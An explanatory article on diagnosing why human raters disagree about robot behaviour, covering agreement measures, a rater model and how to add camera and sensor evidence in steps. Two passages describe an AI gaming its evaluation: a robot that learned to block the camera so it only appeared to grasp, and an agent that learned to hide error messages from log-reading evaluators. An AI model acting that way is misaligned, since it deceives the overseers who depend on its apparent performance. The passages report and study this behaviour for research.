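# How to tell missing evidence from an unclear criterion when people disagree about a robot's behaviour

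## Why people disagree when they rate a robot

Robot developers often rely on people to judge how well a robot works. A camera records the robot attempting a task, and several raters watch the recording and answer a question about it. One complete attempt at a task is an *episode*. The question, with any instructions that define it, is the *criterion*. *Agreement* is how often different raters give the same answer about the same episode, or how close their answers are, when they all judge from the same material. Raters seldom agree completely, and a low agreement figure alone is not enough to tell why they disagree.

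Suppose a robot arm does two jobs. It pushes a peg into a hole in a board, and it picks up a paper cup of water and sets it down a metre away. Ten raters watch one video of each job. The criterion is "the peg is fully seated" for the first job and "the robot handled the cup carefully" for the second. Six raters answer yes and four answer no for each job.

### The peg and the cup

Whether the peg is seated depends on how deep it has gone, and the hole hides the inserted part. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a paper on scoring robot videos automatically, explains that less of an object remains visible the deeper it goes into a cavity, so a score based on appearance can fall while the insertion is going well. The gripper can also block the view. In a test-tube task in *TacCoRL* (2026), which adds touch sensing to robot control, vision cannot confirm that the tube is centred once the gripper and tube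 cover the line where the tube meets the rack. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), in which a robot fitted pegs into holes with 0.1 mm of clearance, tested success using the insertion depth, measured with the arm itself, and images of the upright pegs.

People can miss small errors even when nothing blocks their view. In *Shades of Success*, Genua, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) recorded 180 human-operated robot demonstrations for each of two placement tasks. All of them passed visual inspection, but a geometric check on the final positions rejected five of the block-stacking demonstrations and eight of the can placements. Automatic judges have similar trouble. The AI evaluator in *PROVE* (2026) made 206 errors on 6,500 robot episodes, and in 160 of those errors it accepted a failure. Its hard cases include doors and lids that look shut in the last frames but still have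 a gap of a few millimetres.

The cup case is different because the raters have the same facts but disagree about what "carefully" requires. Suppose the video is excellent and all ten raters see that the gripper dented the cup slightly, the arm moved fast, and no water spilled. One rater takes "carefully" to mean that nothing spilled. Another thinks the dent shows that the robot wasn't careful, and a third objects to the speed.

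In *Human-Centric Grasp State Assessment*, Kobayashi, Isomoto and colleagues (2026) showed 25 people nine videos of a robot carrying a rice ball, a sandwich or a paper cup, and asked them to classify each grasp intuitively as sliding, appropriate or excessive. For eight of the videos, more than 90% chose "appropriate". So people can agree on how to apply a loosely defined word, at least when the behaviour is far from the boundary. The ninth video, of a sandwich, divided the raters. The researchers put this down to an off-centre grip that made the sandwich look slightly distorted. They did not test that explanation, and it leaves open whether raters differed over how much distortion is too much or could not tell whether the sandwich was really squashed.

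### Two causes, and some others

An *evidence condition* is what a group of raters judges an episode from, which can be one video, several views, sensor records, or watching the robot in person. A *decisive fact* is a fact about the episode that the verdict depends on, under a given reading of the criterion. *Missing evidence* means that the evidence condition doesn't give the rater a decisive fact. An *underspecified criterion* is one whose wording leaves the verdict open even when the rater knows all the facts of the episode.

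The peg is mainly a case of missing evidence and the cup mainly a case of an underspecified criterion, but each also involves the other problem. Someone has to decide whether a peg half a millimetre short of the bottom counts as "fully seated". And if "carefully" means "with no more force than necessary", raters need to know the force, which a video does not record. Three annotators in *R2S-Eval* (2026) faced both problems when they compared pairs of robots on four criteria, including "Force / Effort Control", using only videos. All three agreed on the better robot in 78.5% of 200 pairs from one set of tasks and 80.0% of 200 from another. Those figures are for overall preference, so they do not show how well anyone judged force.

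Real evaluations contain the same mixture. *LLM4Robot-Bench* (2026) tested an AI model controlling two robot arms on matched tasks in simulation and in the real world. In the task of aligning a charger with a socket, the simulator applied a fixed geometric tolerance, while a human observer in the laboratory accepted a trial once the alignment looked adequate. The success counts were two out of three in simulation and three out of three in the real world. That is far too few trials to compare the robot's performance, but the task still shows one written criterion being applied in two ways. The whiteboard task is a simpler case because the evidence was available. Its criterion required that all writing be gone, yet the observer accepted trials in which faint marks were still visible, and nobody had decided whether faint marks count as writing.

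Raters can also disagree when neither missing evidence nor an unclear criterion is the cause. A rater may press the wrong key or look away as the cup tips. Such slips tend not to recur, so they lower *repeat consistency*, which is how often a rater gives the same answer when shown the same episode again. Skill also matters, because some raters can't recognize evidence that the video contains. A machinist may notice from the position of the peg's collar that the peg has stopped short, while a novice watching the same video notices nothing. Finally, two people with the same opinion of an episode can give it a 4 and a 5 on a five-point scale because one of them never gives full marks.

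Errors and differences between equally correct answers can explain much of the disagreement, though the share varies. In *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of judgements about toxic online comments, annotators reviewed and sorted their own disagreements. They had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside differing answers that they accepted as equally correct, the figure was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreement came from different interpretations.

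### What language annotation offers

People who label text for AI systems have worked on this problem longer than people who rate robots. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams, and identified five sources of problems. Two of them match the causes discussed here: missing evidence, which they call "impossibility" (the data do not contain enough information to determine the answer), and an unclear criterion, which they call "ambiguity" (the instructions do not contain enough information to determine it). The other three are error, subjectivity (the answer depends on the annotator's values or beliefs) and identity (the annotator is the wrong kind of person, or not a person).

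The terms for different sources of disagreement are easy to confuse. In *From Disagreement to Understanding*, Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) use "ambiguity" for unclear items and "underspecification" for unclear guidelines. They study natural language inference, in which an annotator reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first. In one item, the first sentence mentions plans to take on 25 or 35 more people when a new building opens, and annotators judge whether there is already a waiting list. Some readers infer that there is and some do not, because the sentence leaves the question open. In another item, a commuter halfway to the subway decides to walk instead, and the second sentence says the commuter woke early and decided to walk. Annotators disagree about when the decision happens because the guidelines do not specify the time at which to evaluate the sentence.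 Jayaweera and Dorr think clearer instructions can usually resolve disagreements caused by the guidelines, but they report that no established method separates the two kinds of disagreement.

The analogy with robots is limited. There may be no further fact about the waiting list to look up, whereas the peg did stop at some depth, and a sensor could have recorded it. Robot studies therefore have an advantage, because an experimenter can often supply the missing fact and see whether the ratings change.

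Some annotation projects try to find the cause of disagreement by ruling out unclear guidelines. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), annotators first worked through about 50 pilot samples so that the researchers could find and fix gaps in the guidelines. Five annotators then labelled each sample independently. All five gave different labels in only about 1% of cases, and the paper concludes that the remaining disagreement did not come from unclear guidelines. This conclusion seems premature, because a gap in a guideline usually divides people into two camps, one for each natural reading, and seldom produces five different answers. The ten raters of the cup would therefore pass this test easily.

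In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested how added context or guidelines affected people's ratings. Crowd workers rated the similarity of 50 pairs of words and the toxicity of 50 online comments, marking a range of acceptable values for each item rather than a single point. A wide range meant that the worker was unsure, which Chen and Zhang call ambiguity. Ranges that overlapped less than chance would predict meant that workers disagreed with each other. Separate groups of 25 workers then rated the same items either as before, with added context (example sentences, or the comment being replied to), or with guidelines that other workers had written after discussing their disagreements.

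Context reduced ambiguity in the most ambiguous tenth of items, by 21.4% for words and 25.7% for comments. Guidelines reduced disagreement in the most disputed tenth, by 22.2% for words and 11.2% for comments. Each tenth contains just five of the 50 items, and extreme items tend to look less extreme when measured again. But that effect should have appeared under both interventions, and only the matching one (context for ambiguity, guidelines for disagreement) produced a statistically significant reduction. The mismatched intervention sometimes seemed to make ratings worse. Average disagreement was slightly higher when every item had context, though the difference was not significant by the study's own threshold. On the most disputed word pairs, the new guidelines significantly increased ambiguity, perhaps because they gave people more to consider.

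### Why the cause matters

Missing evidence can be remedied with a second camera, a depth reading or a force sensor, but an underspecified criterion requires somebody, often a different person, to decide what is wanted. Neither remedy substitutes for the other. A force sensor in the gripper will not settle whether a small dent is acceptable, and a precise rule about seating depth is of little use to raters who cannot see the depth. A wrong diagnosis can also harm the raters. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which annotation managers treated all low-agreement work as error, rejected it and declined to pay for it, although widespread low agreement more likely indicates a problem with the task.

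A well-known case of missing evidence dates from 2017, when OpenAI and DeepMind were training simulated robots on human preferences. A person watched two short clips and chose the better one, and the algorithm learned from many such choices what to aim for. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The criterion was clear enough, but the evaluators couldn't judge depth, so the developers added thick white lines to the scene as a visual cue. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) later gave a formal model of evaluators who see only part of what happens.

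The case also shows that high agreement doesn't rule out missing evidence. Missing evidence can cause raters to disagree, but raters who all watch the same misleading view may well all give the same wrong answer.

### Putting a number on agreement

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of episodes on which two raters give the same verdict. Some of that would happen even if both were guessing, so researchers often use a chance-corrected measure such as Cohen's kappa:

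κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Suppose two raters judge the same 100 peg episodes. Both answer "seated" for 45 and both answer "not seated" for 35, so observed agreement is 0.80. Expected agreement is calculated from each rater's totals, as *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* sets out. The first rater answered "seated" 60 times and the second 50 times. If their answers were unrelated, they would both answer "seated" in 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 of episodes and "not seated" in 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so expected agreement is 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains that a kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance; a negative value means worse than chance. Kappa can mislead when nearly all verdicts are the same.

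For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation is the share of variance in ratings due to differences between episodes rather than to raters and noise. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it can be used with many raters, missing ratings and ordered scales.

Averaged ratings look much more reliable than a single person's, so only the reliability of a single person's ratings shows how well people agree. In *Eval-Actions* (2026), ten experts scored robot videos from 1 to 10, and the intraclass correlation was 0.88 for a single expert and 0.99 for the average of all ten.

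Genua and colleagues had 15 raters score 105 simulated robot executions from 1 to 5. The single-rater intraclass correlation was 0.82 and alpha was 0.76, but among the 81 successful executions they fell to 0.58 and 0.52. Some of that drop is probably arithmetic, because the executions differ less without the failures, so the same rater noise makes up more of the spread in scores. Some may come from misalignments too small to see on video. Raters may also have wanted different things from a successful execution. These explanations can't be distinguished using the coefficients alone.

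### From a number to a cause

An experiment can help tell missing evidence from an unclear criterion. The experimenter keeps the episodes and the criterion fixed and gives comparable groups of raters different evidence: one video, several views, the *full state* (positions, contacts and forces, where measured), or the chance to watch in person. If raters who see one video split six to four over the peg, and raters who also get a depth reading nearly all agree, the first group probably disagreed because they didn't know the depth.

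Agreement about the cup may stay about level however much evidence the raters get, which is called a *plateau*. The experimenter then takes the second step, which is to keep the richest evidence and change the criterion, for instance to "no water left the cup and the cup has no lasting dent". If agreement now rises, the old wording was probably keeping agreement low. The plateau alone doesn't show this, because agreement also stays level when nobody measured the force that mattered, or when raters had the force readings but couldn't interpret them.

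## How more evidence can raise, lower or leave agreement unchanged

Giving raters more evidence about an episode can raise their agreement, lower it or leave it unchanged. The effect depends on what each rater assumes about the facts they can't see and how they interpret the criterion. We can separate these two factors with a simple model of one rater.

### A model of one rater

The state of an episode, *s*, is the complete set of physical facts about it. For the robot that carries a paper cup, *s* includes the path of the arm, the force of the gripper and what happened to the water. The evidence condition maps the state to an observation, *o* = O(*s*), such as a video from one camera. Different states can produce the same observation. For example, a gentle grip and an excessive one can look alike on video.

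From the observation the rater forms a belief, B(*s* | *o*), which gives a probability to each state that might lie behind it. The rater also has a reading of the criterion, R(*s*), which is 1 for states that count as "careful" and 0 for all others. Combining the two gives the probability, in that rater's opinion, that the robot was careful:

p = Σ B(*s* | *o*) × R(*s*), summed over all states *s*

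If two raters both think there is a 30% chance that the gripper squeezed too hard, the one who counts that as careless arrives at p = 0.7, while the one who ignores force arrives at p = 1. If people answer yes when p is above 0.5, no when it is below, and toss a coin when it is exactly 0.5, both raters answer yes, so you can't tell from their answers that they read the criterion differently.

Now suppose that the raters get the full state, including the force, and understand it. Each then knows *s*, so p is R(*s*), and apart from slips they can disagree only if their readings differ. Halpern and Kets (2012), in *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs*, proved a related result in formal logic. People must end up with identical beliefs if they start with the same beliefs, interpret all statements alike and receive the same information, with everyone aware that everyone has received it.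 The result fails once interpretations differ. In their simplest example only one state is possible, so neither person is uncertain about it, yet they disagree because one takes a sentence to be true in that state and the other takes it to be false.

The condition that raters understand the full state is hard to meet. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, list three obstacles to getting a correct evaluation from a person. The person may not have access to everything that happened. They may have access but be unable to work out what matters, as when someone reads every line of a proof and still cannot tell whether it is correct. Or they may be unable to express their values as an explicit number. A force trace (a record of the gripper's force over time) removes only the first obstacle.

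### What follows when an evaluator sees only part of an episode

Lang and colleagues' theory of learning from human feedback uses similar parts. An evaluator compares two episodes and chooses the first with probability σ(β(G₁ − G₂)). Here G is the total value of an episode to the evaluator, β is how reliably the evaluator picks the more valuable episode, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. An evaluator who sees only part of each episode cannot use G, so in the model they use its average over the states they consider possible, weighted by their belief in each.

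Standard training methods treat the evaluator's choices as if the evaluator had seen everything. Lang and colleagues proved that, with unlimited comparisons and observations that depend only on the state, such training favours whatever behaviour looks best to the evaluator on average. If that behaviour is not truly the best, it must have at least one of two faults relative to the best behaviour. In "deceptive inflation", the system looks better by making the evaluator overestimate it more. In "overjustification", the system gives up real value so that the evaluator underestimates it less.

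Their examples concern a software agent that installs programs while an evaluator reads the log. In one, the agent can suppress error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the evaluator may suspect a hidden failure or assume that the agent never tried to install it. If the evaluator is not suspicious enough, the agent learns to hide its errors. In the other example, a successful installation leaves no message by default. If the evaluator is too suspicious of missing messages, the agent learns to print long logs that the evaluator would rather not read. The fault the agent learns therefore depends on what the evaluator assumes about the missing information.

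These proofs concern one evaluator with fixed values, so they establish nothing directly about agreement between raters. Lang and colleagues do note that beliefs can differ from person to person, and the model extends easily to several raters if each has their own B and R. (Later work by Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, moves the gap from the evaluator to the learning algorithm, whose mistaken beliefs about the state then distort the values it learns.)

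### Four invented cases

Suppose raters A and B judge the same 100 episodes of the robot carrying the cup. In 40 of them the gripper uses too much force, and nothing else goes wrong in any episode. The video does not show force. For each episode, let *a* and *b* be the chances that A and B answer yes. If they answer independently, the chance that they agree is

*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

and the average of this over all 100 episodes is the expected agreement.

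**Independent guesses.** Both raters think the robot is careless if it uses too much force, but neither knows how hard it gripped, so each tosses a coin to decide whether it was careless. They both answer yes a quarter of the time and both answer no a quarter of the time, so agreement is 0.5. With a force trace, both answer no for the same 40 episodes and yes for the other 60, and agreement rises to 1.0.

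The raters again read the criterion alike, but both assume the robot grips gently unless they see otherwise. Both answer yes to all 100 videos, so agreement is 1.0, although by their own standard they are wrong about 40 of them. After seeing the force trace, both raters correct those 40 verdicts, and agreement stays at 1.0.

More evidence can lower agreement when people interpret the criterion differently. Suppose A considers grip force and B considers only spills. In 100 videos without spills, A assumes the grip is gentle, so both answer yes every time and agreement is 1.0. After they see the force traces, A changes 40 answers to no and B changes none, so agreement falls to 0.6.

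**A second camera.** The experimenter gives the raters from the case of independent guesses a second camera view instead of the force trace. This view doesn't show force either, so they keep guessing at random and agreement stays at 0.5.

| Case | Added evidence | Agreement before | Agreement after | Wrong by the rater's own reading, before | Wrong by the rater's own reading, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
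| Independent guesses | Force trace | 0.5 | 1.0 | 50% | 0% |
| A shared assumption | Force trace | 1.0 | 1.0 | 40% | 0% |
| Different readings | Force trace | 1.0 | 0.6 | A 40%, B 0% | 0% |
| A second camera | Another view | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |

Real figures would be less tidy, if only because random slips keep agreement below 1.0. But these cases show that missing evidence causes disagreement only when raters fill the gap differently. The coin-tossers and the raters with a shared assumption lack the same fact, and it is decisive in the same 40 episodes. A force trace raises agreement by 0.5 for the coin-tossers but leaves it unchanged for the other pair. An experimenter who saw no rise for the second pair might conclude, quite wrongly, that force didn't matter to their verdicts.

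### Agreement is not accuracy

The shared assumption can be reasonable. Suppose A and B know that the robot grips too hard in 40% of episodes but cannot tell which ones. For any single video, "careful" is then the better guess, and raters who always choose it are wrong 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Two sensible, well-informed raters would therefore agree every time and miss every bad grip. Lang and colleagues point out that an ideal reasoner who knew exactly how a system behaves could give feedback that was correct on average without observing anything. Such feedback would be of little use to someone who needs to know whether the robot crushed a particular cup.

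Psychologists have found something similar when people judge each other. Kenny (2021) measures consensus as the share of the variation in ratings that is due to the person being rated. It is about 0.20 among strangers and about 0.40 among long acquaintances. He attributes all of the consensus among strangers to shared stereotypes, and all of the consensus among long acquaintances to the person's actual personality. As people get to know someone, their better knowledge raises consensus, but they also rely less on the stereotype, which lowers it. These effects largely offset each other, so acquaintance and consensus are only weakly related. Raters who all assume that a smoothly moving arm also has a light grip would be relying on a stereotype of this kind.

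People can also agree on how to use a worthless cue. Bjornsdottir (2021), in *Consensus Enables Accurate Social Judgments*, distinguishes consensus about a cue from the cue's validity, and describes consensus as necessary but not sufficient for accuracy. For robot ratings, consensus is necessary for accuracy only if everyone applies the same standard. In the case of different readings, A and B are each completely accurate by their own reading once they have the force trace, but they still disagree about 40 episodes.

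### Differences that the video hides

Before A and B see the force trace, they give identical answers, so no statistical analysis of those answers could show that they read the criterion differently. Collecting more such answers would not help.

Lang and Forré's model shows why. It treats a person's evaluation as a sum over features of the episode, with each feature's believed strength multiplied by how much the person likes or dislikes it. A believes that the excess force is zero in every video, so A's dislike of force is always multiplied by zero and never affects the total. B is indifferent to force, so it never affects B's total either. Lang and colleagues proved more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons and exact knowledge of the evaluator's beliefs, feedback may be compatible with many different sets of values, and no learning method can pick out the true one without further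 assumptions. Lang and Forré show that this ambiguity disappears when the person's beliefs across all the observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. For the cup, that means including some episodes in which the rater believes that the force was high.

The drop in agreement from 1.0 to 0.6 is useful because the force trace revealed an unsettled question about the criterion without making anyone's judgement worse. An experimenter who judged evidence conditions by agreement would choose the video and miss that question.

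The effects can also cancel, leaving agreement unchanged. Suppose A knows that 40% of the grips are too hard and, without the force trace, answers no to 40 of the 100 videos picked at random. B still answers yes to everything, so they agree on 60. With the force trace, A rejects the 40 episodes that really had too much force, and they agree on 60 again. But A's verdicts have gone from 52% correct to 100% correct by A's own reading. Their disagreements were on a random set of episodes before and are now on exactly those with excessive force, so an experimenter can notice the change by looking at individual episodes, but not from the overall agreement figure.

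The psychologist David Kenny reached a similar conclusion about judgements of people in 1991, with a model in which greater acquaintance can increase accuracy without increasing consensus. He considered the overlap in what judges have observed and the similarity of their "meaning systems" to be among the most important and most neglected quantities. *Interpersonal Perception and Metaperception in Nonoverlapping Social Groups* (Malloy, Albright and colleagues, 1997) defines the second as how similarly judges interpret the same acts. It also cites earlier results that suggest shared observation matters: the average correlation was about 0.44 between judges who knew a person from the same setting and about 0.25 between judges who knew the person from different settings. When all the raters in a robot study watch the same recording, the overlap is complete, so differences of interpretation are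 easier to find.

You still can't tell from the answers alone whether people disagree because they lack evidence or because the criterion is unclear. Halpern and Kets proved that any model in which people share their starting beliefs but interpret words differently can be converted into one in which they interpret words alike but start from different beliefs, with all the same statements true in both. The reverse conversion is not always possible. Someone who has only a table of verdicts can therefore explain a disagreement over the cup either way. If they also know the force, and know that the raters know it, they can rule out the explanation that the raters merely hold different beliefs about the grip.

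### Real raters and additional information

People who disagree often expect better information to bring the other person round. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes a result by Kartik, Lee and Suen that, under certain conditions, two people with different starting beliefs about an unknown quantity each expect a more informative signal to move the other's estimate towards their own starting view. The result assumes that both have the same quantity in mind and agree on how the signal depends on it. If A uses "careful" to mean low force and B uses it to mean no spills, this assumption fails, and the result gives A no reason to expect the force trace to persuade B.

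Studies of weather forecasters suggest that more evidence may raise agreement but still leave it well short of perfect. *Effects of Stress on Judgment and Decision Making In Dynamic Tasks* (Hammond and Lusk, 1991) describes studies in which experts estimated the probability of a microburst, a sudden downward rush of air that is dangerous to aircraft. There was some evidence that forecasters agreed more as they received more relevant information. But in one study they agreed only modestly, even though the researchers gave them specific and perfectly reliable values for the warning signs. Agreement was lower in a second study, where forecasters watched storms develop much as they would at work and had to judge the warning signs for themselves. The two studies also differed in other ways, so the difference in agreement can't be attributed to the evidence alone.

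The forecasters disagreed about the less direct warning signs mainly because they drew different inferences, not because they perceived the basic data differently. The four cases leave out this inference step, since in them anyone with a force trace knows whether the force was too high. Real raters might all see the same brief peak in the trace and still disagree about whether it was enough to weaken the cup.

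Measured agreement can also depend on the unit of analysis. In *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026) had ten professional translators score English-to-Korean translations in three conditions: segments on their own, complete documents from one translation system, and documents that mixed segments from several systems. Complete documents produced the highest agreement of the three when the researchers calculated it per document, and the lowest when they calculated it per segment. A researcher could therefore use the same ratings to report either that context raised agreement or that it lowered agreement.

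The average scores hardly moved, from 85.6 out of 100 for single segments to 86.1 for complete documents and 86.9 for mixed ones. Yet people easily noticed the mixing when asked about it. In a separate test with 102 pairs of passages, raters identified the unmixed passage as the work of a single translator 87.3% of the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that translators had nowhere to record what they had noticed about the whole document, because the scoring procedure required a judgement of each segment. A force trace could likewise go unused if the criterion were only whether the cup reached the table.

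## Choosing the recorded evidence: one video, several cameras, full state

Before adding evidence, an experimenter needs to know which facts it will reveal. If agreement then stays the same, the experimenter can at least say which facts the raters had when they still disagreed. The first step is to list the ways raters might interpret the criterion.

### Listing the decisive facts

*Out of Sight, Out of Mind?* (2026), a study of AI-generated videos, describes two ways people read a criterion differently. They may apply different thresholds, such as how flat an air mattress must be to count as fully deflated. They may also disagree about which flaws matter, so that one annotator ignores a small physical inconsistency and another fails the video because of it. For the paper cup, people could disagree about how deep a dent must be to count, or about whether dents matter at all.

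One way to collect readings is to show several people the starting scene, but not the outcome, and ask what would make them answer no. In *PROVE*, an AI model that wrote success conditions from the instruction alone could require the robot to close a cabinet door that was already open. Showing the model the starting scene helped remove such conditions. The system also fixes its conditions before it examines the final images, so the outcome can't influence them.

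Under each reading of the criterion, different facts decide the verdict, and the experimenter marks which evidence condition shows each fact. The table below lists these facts and conditions for the cup, assuming one camera in front, two more at the side and back, and sensor records of gripper force and arm position.

| Reading of "carefully" | Decisive fact | Front video | Three cameras | Three cameras and sensor records |
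|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spilled | Whether water left the cup | Front side only | Yes | Yes |
| No lasting dent | Shape of the cup after release | Front side only | Yes | Yes |
| Gentle grip | Highest gripper force | No | No | Yes |
| Unhurried movement | Speed of the arm | Roughly | Roughly | Yes |
| Cup still sound | Strength of the cup wall afterwards | No | No | No |

We can use the table to predict where agreement could rise. If raters care about grip force, the extra cameras should help little, but the sensor records may help. If they care whether the cup wall has weakened, nothing in this study will help, because nobody tested the cup afterwards. The entries can change between episodes, since the gripper may cover a dent in one video and leave it visible in another, so someone has to check the recordings of each episode rather than fill in the table from the camera plan.

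*PROVE* has a useful model for such a check. It lists ten general conditions, such as "a door, drawer, or appliance head is fully closed", and a few possible end states for each. For the door, these are closed, slightly open, clearly open and unknown, where "unknown" means that the images can't confirm the state. *PROVE* counts unknown as failure, which is a cautious choice when the result will train a robot. A study of disagreement should keep "unknown" separate, because those are the episodes where more evidence could change the verdict.

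### Adding evidence in steps

Evidence conditions are nested when each one contains everything in the one before it. The first group of raters gets the front video, the second gets the same video plus two more views, and the third gets all of that plus the sensor records. In the rater model given earlier, each addition can only reduce the number of states that fit what the rater has observed.

Results are hard to interpret when the conditions aren't nested. Suppose the second group sees the side view instead of the front view, and agreement doesn't change. The side view may have revealed a dent but hidden a spill, so the gain and loss of evidence cancelled out. Nested conditions prevent that loss because each one keeps all the evidence from the one before, although raters may still cope badly with too much material.

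The order of the steps also matters. If the side camera and the force record both show a hard squeeze, whichever is added second will seem to contribute little. Giving a fourth group only the front video and the force record shows the effect of the force record without the extra cameras.

Each step should change only one thing, but adding cameras often changes other things too. Three views on one screen may each be smaller than the single view was, or raters may spend longer on the episode because there is more to watch. The experimenter should keep picture size, resolution and viewing time the same where possible. An experimenter who also wants to test sharper images should do so in a separate step, using the same camera angle at a higher resolution.

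Replay and slow motion give raters another chance to notice what a recording already contains, so the same rule on replay should apply in every condition. *PROVE*'s main annotator worked from the instruction, the starting scene and the final images from three cameras, and could watch the full recording in ambiguous cases. A second annotator relabelled 1,000 episodes and gave the same verdict on 95.4% of them. This high agreement doesn't show how much the replays contributed, because they were an option for ambiguous episodes rather than a separate condition.

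The period the evidence covers can matter more than the number of cameras. In one *PROVE* episode, the robot was told to lower the heat under a kettle. The knob ended in the low range, but the robot had turned it up to get there. More cameras on the final scene would not reveal this, but one image from before the robot moved would.

The effect of sound is easy to isolate, because one group can watch with the sound on and another with it off. Raters with sound might hear a peg click as it reaches the bottom of its hole. Force traces are harder to use because raters need to know what a normal value looks like. Everyone who gets a trace should get the same short explanation of its scale. It should not say how much force is too much, since that would change the criterion.

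More technical data isn't always more informative. Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, simulated two robot tasks and kept 500 episodes of each that had passed a simple automatic check, though many had actually failed. Bedi then trained one detector on the movements of the robot's joints and another on three measurements from the final camera image (the object's position in two directions and its visible area). When the robot had to insert a peg, the joint detector caught 65% of the hidden failures and the image detector caught 94%. When it had to pass a cube from one arm to the other, they caught 97% and 99%. Adding force data to the joint detector made no measurable difference.

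These are automatic detectors, and Bedi warns that the joint figures are optimistic because the simulator had no sensor noise. The differences in joint speed that separated success from failure were around one part in a thousand, too small for a real robot's sensors to pick up. The study also tests joint data and images separately, so it doesn't show how well they would work together. But it is a good reason to check which data show the decisive fact before paying for a force sensor.

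### What "full state" leaves out

The full state of an episode includes only what somebody measured or simulated. On a real robot, the current in the gripper's motor may be used to estimate the force on the cup, but friction in the mechanism can make that estimate inaccurate. A simulator has exact values, but only for the things it models. If it treats the cup as a rigid object, it can't determine whether the cup would have been dented, so more simulator data won't help raters who care about dents.

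An experimenter may pass on the wrong fact even when the simulator holds the right one. Simulated benchmarks use short programs, called success checkers, to decide from the simulator's data whether the robot completed its task. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) audited the checkers for 142 tasks in three benchmarks and found 61 defects across 49 of the tasks. Forty defects let an unfinished task pass, and 21 rejected a valid result. One checker counted an object as placed on a stand while the gripper still held it 21 cm above, because it checked the command to open the gripper and not the force of the fingers on the object, which the simulator could also have supplied.

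Other defects came from the conditions the checker applied. One instruction was to pick up two bottles, but the checker also required both to be at the centre of the table. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of how AI systems check physical tasks, cites an analysis of 413 failed episodes from one agent. In 79, the success criterion included something the instruction had not stated, and in 19 the checker contradicted the instruction. In *PROVE*, the built-in checks of a simulated kitchen benchmark matched human verdicts on only 69.09% of 6,500 episodes.

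A checker's verdict depends on one interpretation of the criterion. Raters who see "success" beside the video may adopt that interpretation, which would raise agreement without teaching anyone a new fact about the episode. The full-state condition should give raters the measurements, with units and a note on how each was obtained, but not the verdict.

### Hidden views and extra cameras

The most detailed test of camera evidence for judging robots used AI models as the judges. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) built the benchmark RRM-Bench-1K from 1,117 videos of real robots. The robots had five designs and attempted 52 tasks, and up to three cameras recorded each attempt. The robots ran learned control programs, so their failures arose naturally.

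Annotators separately labelled which parts of the task were complete at each moment and whether each camera view contained enough evidence to judge the task. They judged completion from whichever views showed the decisive conditions. If no view could establish an effect, they left it unresolved, and the researchers excluded it from the scores. Of the 1,117 videos, 715 gave sufficient evidence, 374 partial and 28 insufficient. So 36% of single views fell short, even though researchers had set up the platform for evaluating robots. A study that relies on one camera should expect some missing evidence.

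For 347 of the weaker views, the benchmark also had a sufficient view of the same attempt. The researchers could therefore change the camera while keeping the robot's behaviour the same, which a study of human raters also needs to do. They asked each AI evaluator, second by second, whether the task was advancing or being undone, and scored the answers with Macro-F1. This is the average of two F1 scores, one for advances and one for setbacks, and each is high only if the evaluator finds most cases of that kind and raises few false alarms. About 90% of the changes were advances, so an evaluator that always answered "advancing" would score 0.474.

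Of the 26 evaluators that could work from a single view, 24 scored lower with the weaker view, 15 of them by at least 0.04. Two models had the largest drop, 0.129. RynnValue-8B, a specialised evaluator, fell from 0.570 to 0.441, and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-6 Luna fell from 0.466 to 0.337. The other two evaluators scored slightly higher with the weaker view, though one of them scored below 0.22 with either view.

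None of the evaluators had a way to report that the evidence was insufficient. Twenty-two views contained no evidence of the task. When the researchers showed seven general-purpose models pairs of moments from these views, six reported progress for 55% to 99% of the changes. When the models saw the whole video in order, their scores barely changed, which is more sensible when there is nothing to see. Human raters who could answer only "yes" or "no" would have the same difficulty.

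Extra cameras helped some evaluators. On 205 clips with three synchronised views, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.635 at comparing pairs of moments with only the main view and 0.727 with all three. The three-view score was also 0.048 higher than a majority vote over its single-view answers, so the model was combining information across views. Two other general-purpose models gained 0.042 and 0.022. But when the models saw whole videos in order, a majority vote over single views beat the combined input for all four models in the comparison.

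GPT-6.1 Sol gained 0.086 even on clips where each of the three views was already sufficient, almost as much as its overall gain of 0.092, so some of the gain did not come from supplying missing evidence. The extra views presumably made facts that were already visible easier to recognise. The same could happen with people, so a study should include episodes in which the front video already shows every decisive fact. If the extra cameras raise agreement just as much in those episodes, the experimenter can't attribute the rise in the others to facts that the front video had hidden.

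How the judge receives the views also matters. Five specialised evaluators that take each camera as a separate input gained between 0.048 and 0.101 on attempts with three cameras. Even when their main view was weak, all five did better with three cameras than they had with a single sufficient view. But four of the five were built for three cameras, and in the single-camera test the researchers had to fill all three inputs with the same picture. Part of those four evaluators' gain may simply come from no longer receiving duplicate images. A sixth evaluator, which received the views tiled into one image, did not improve.

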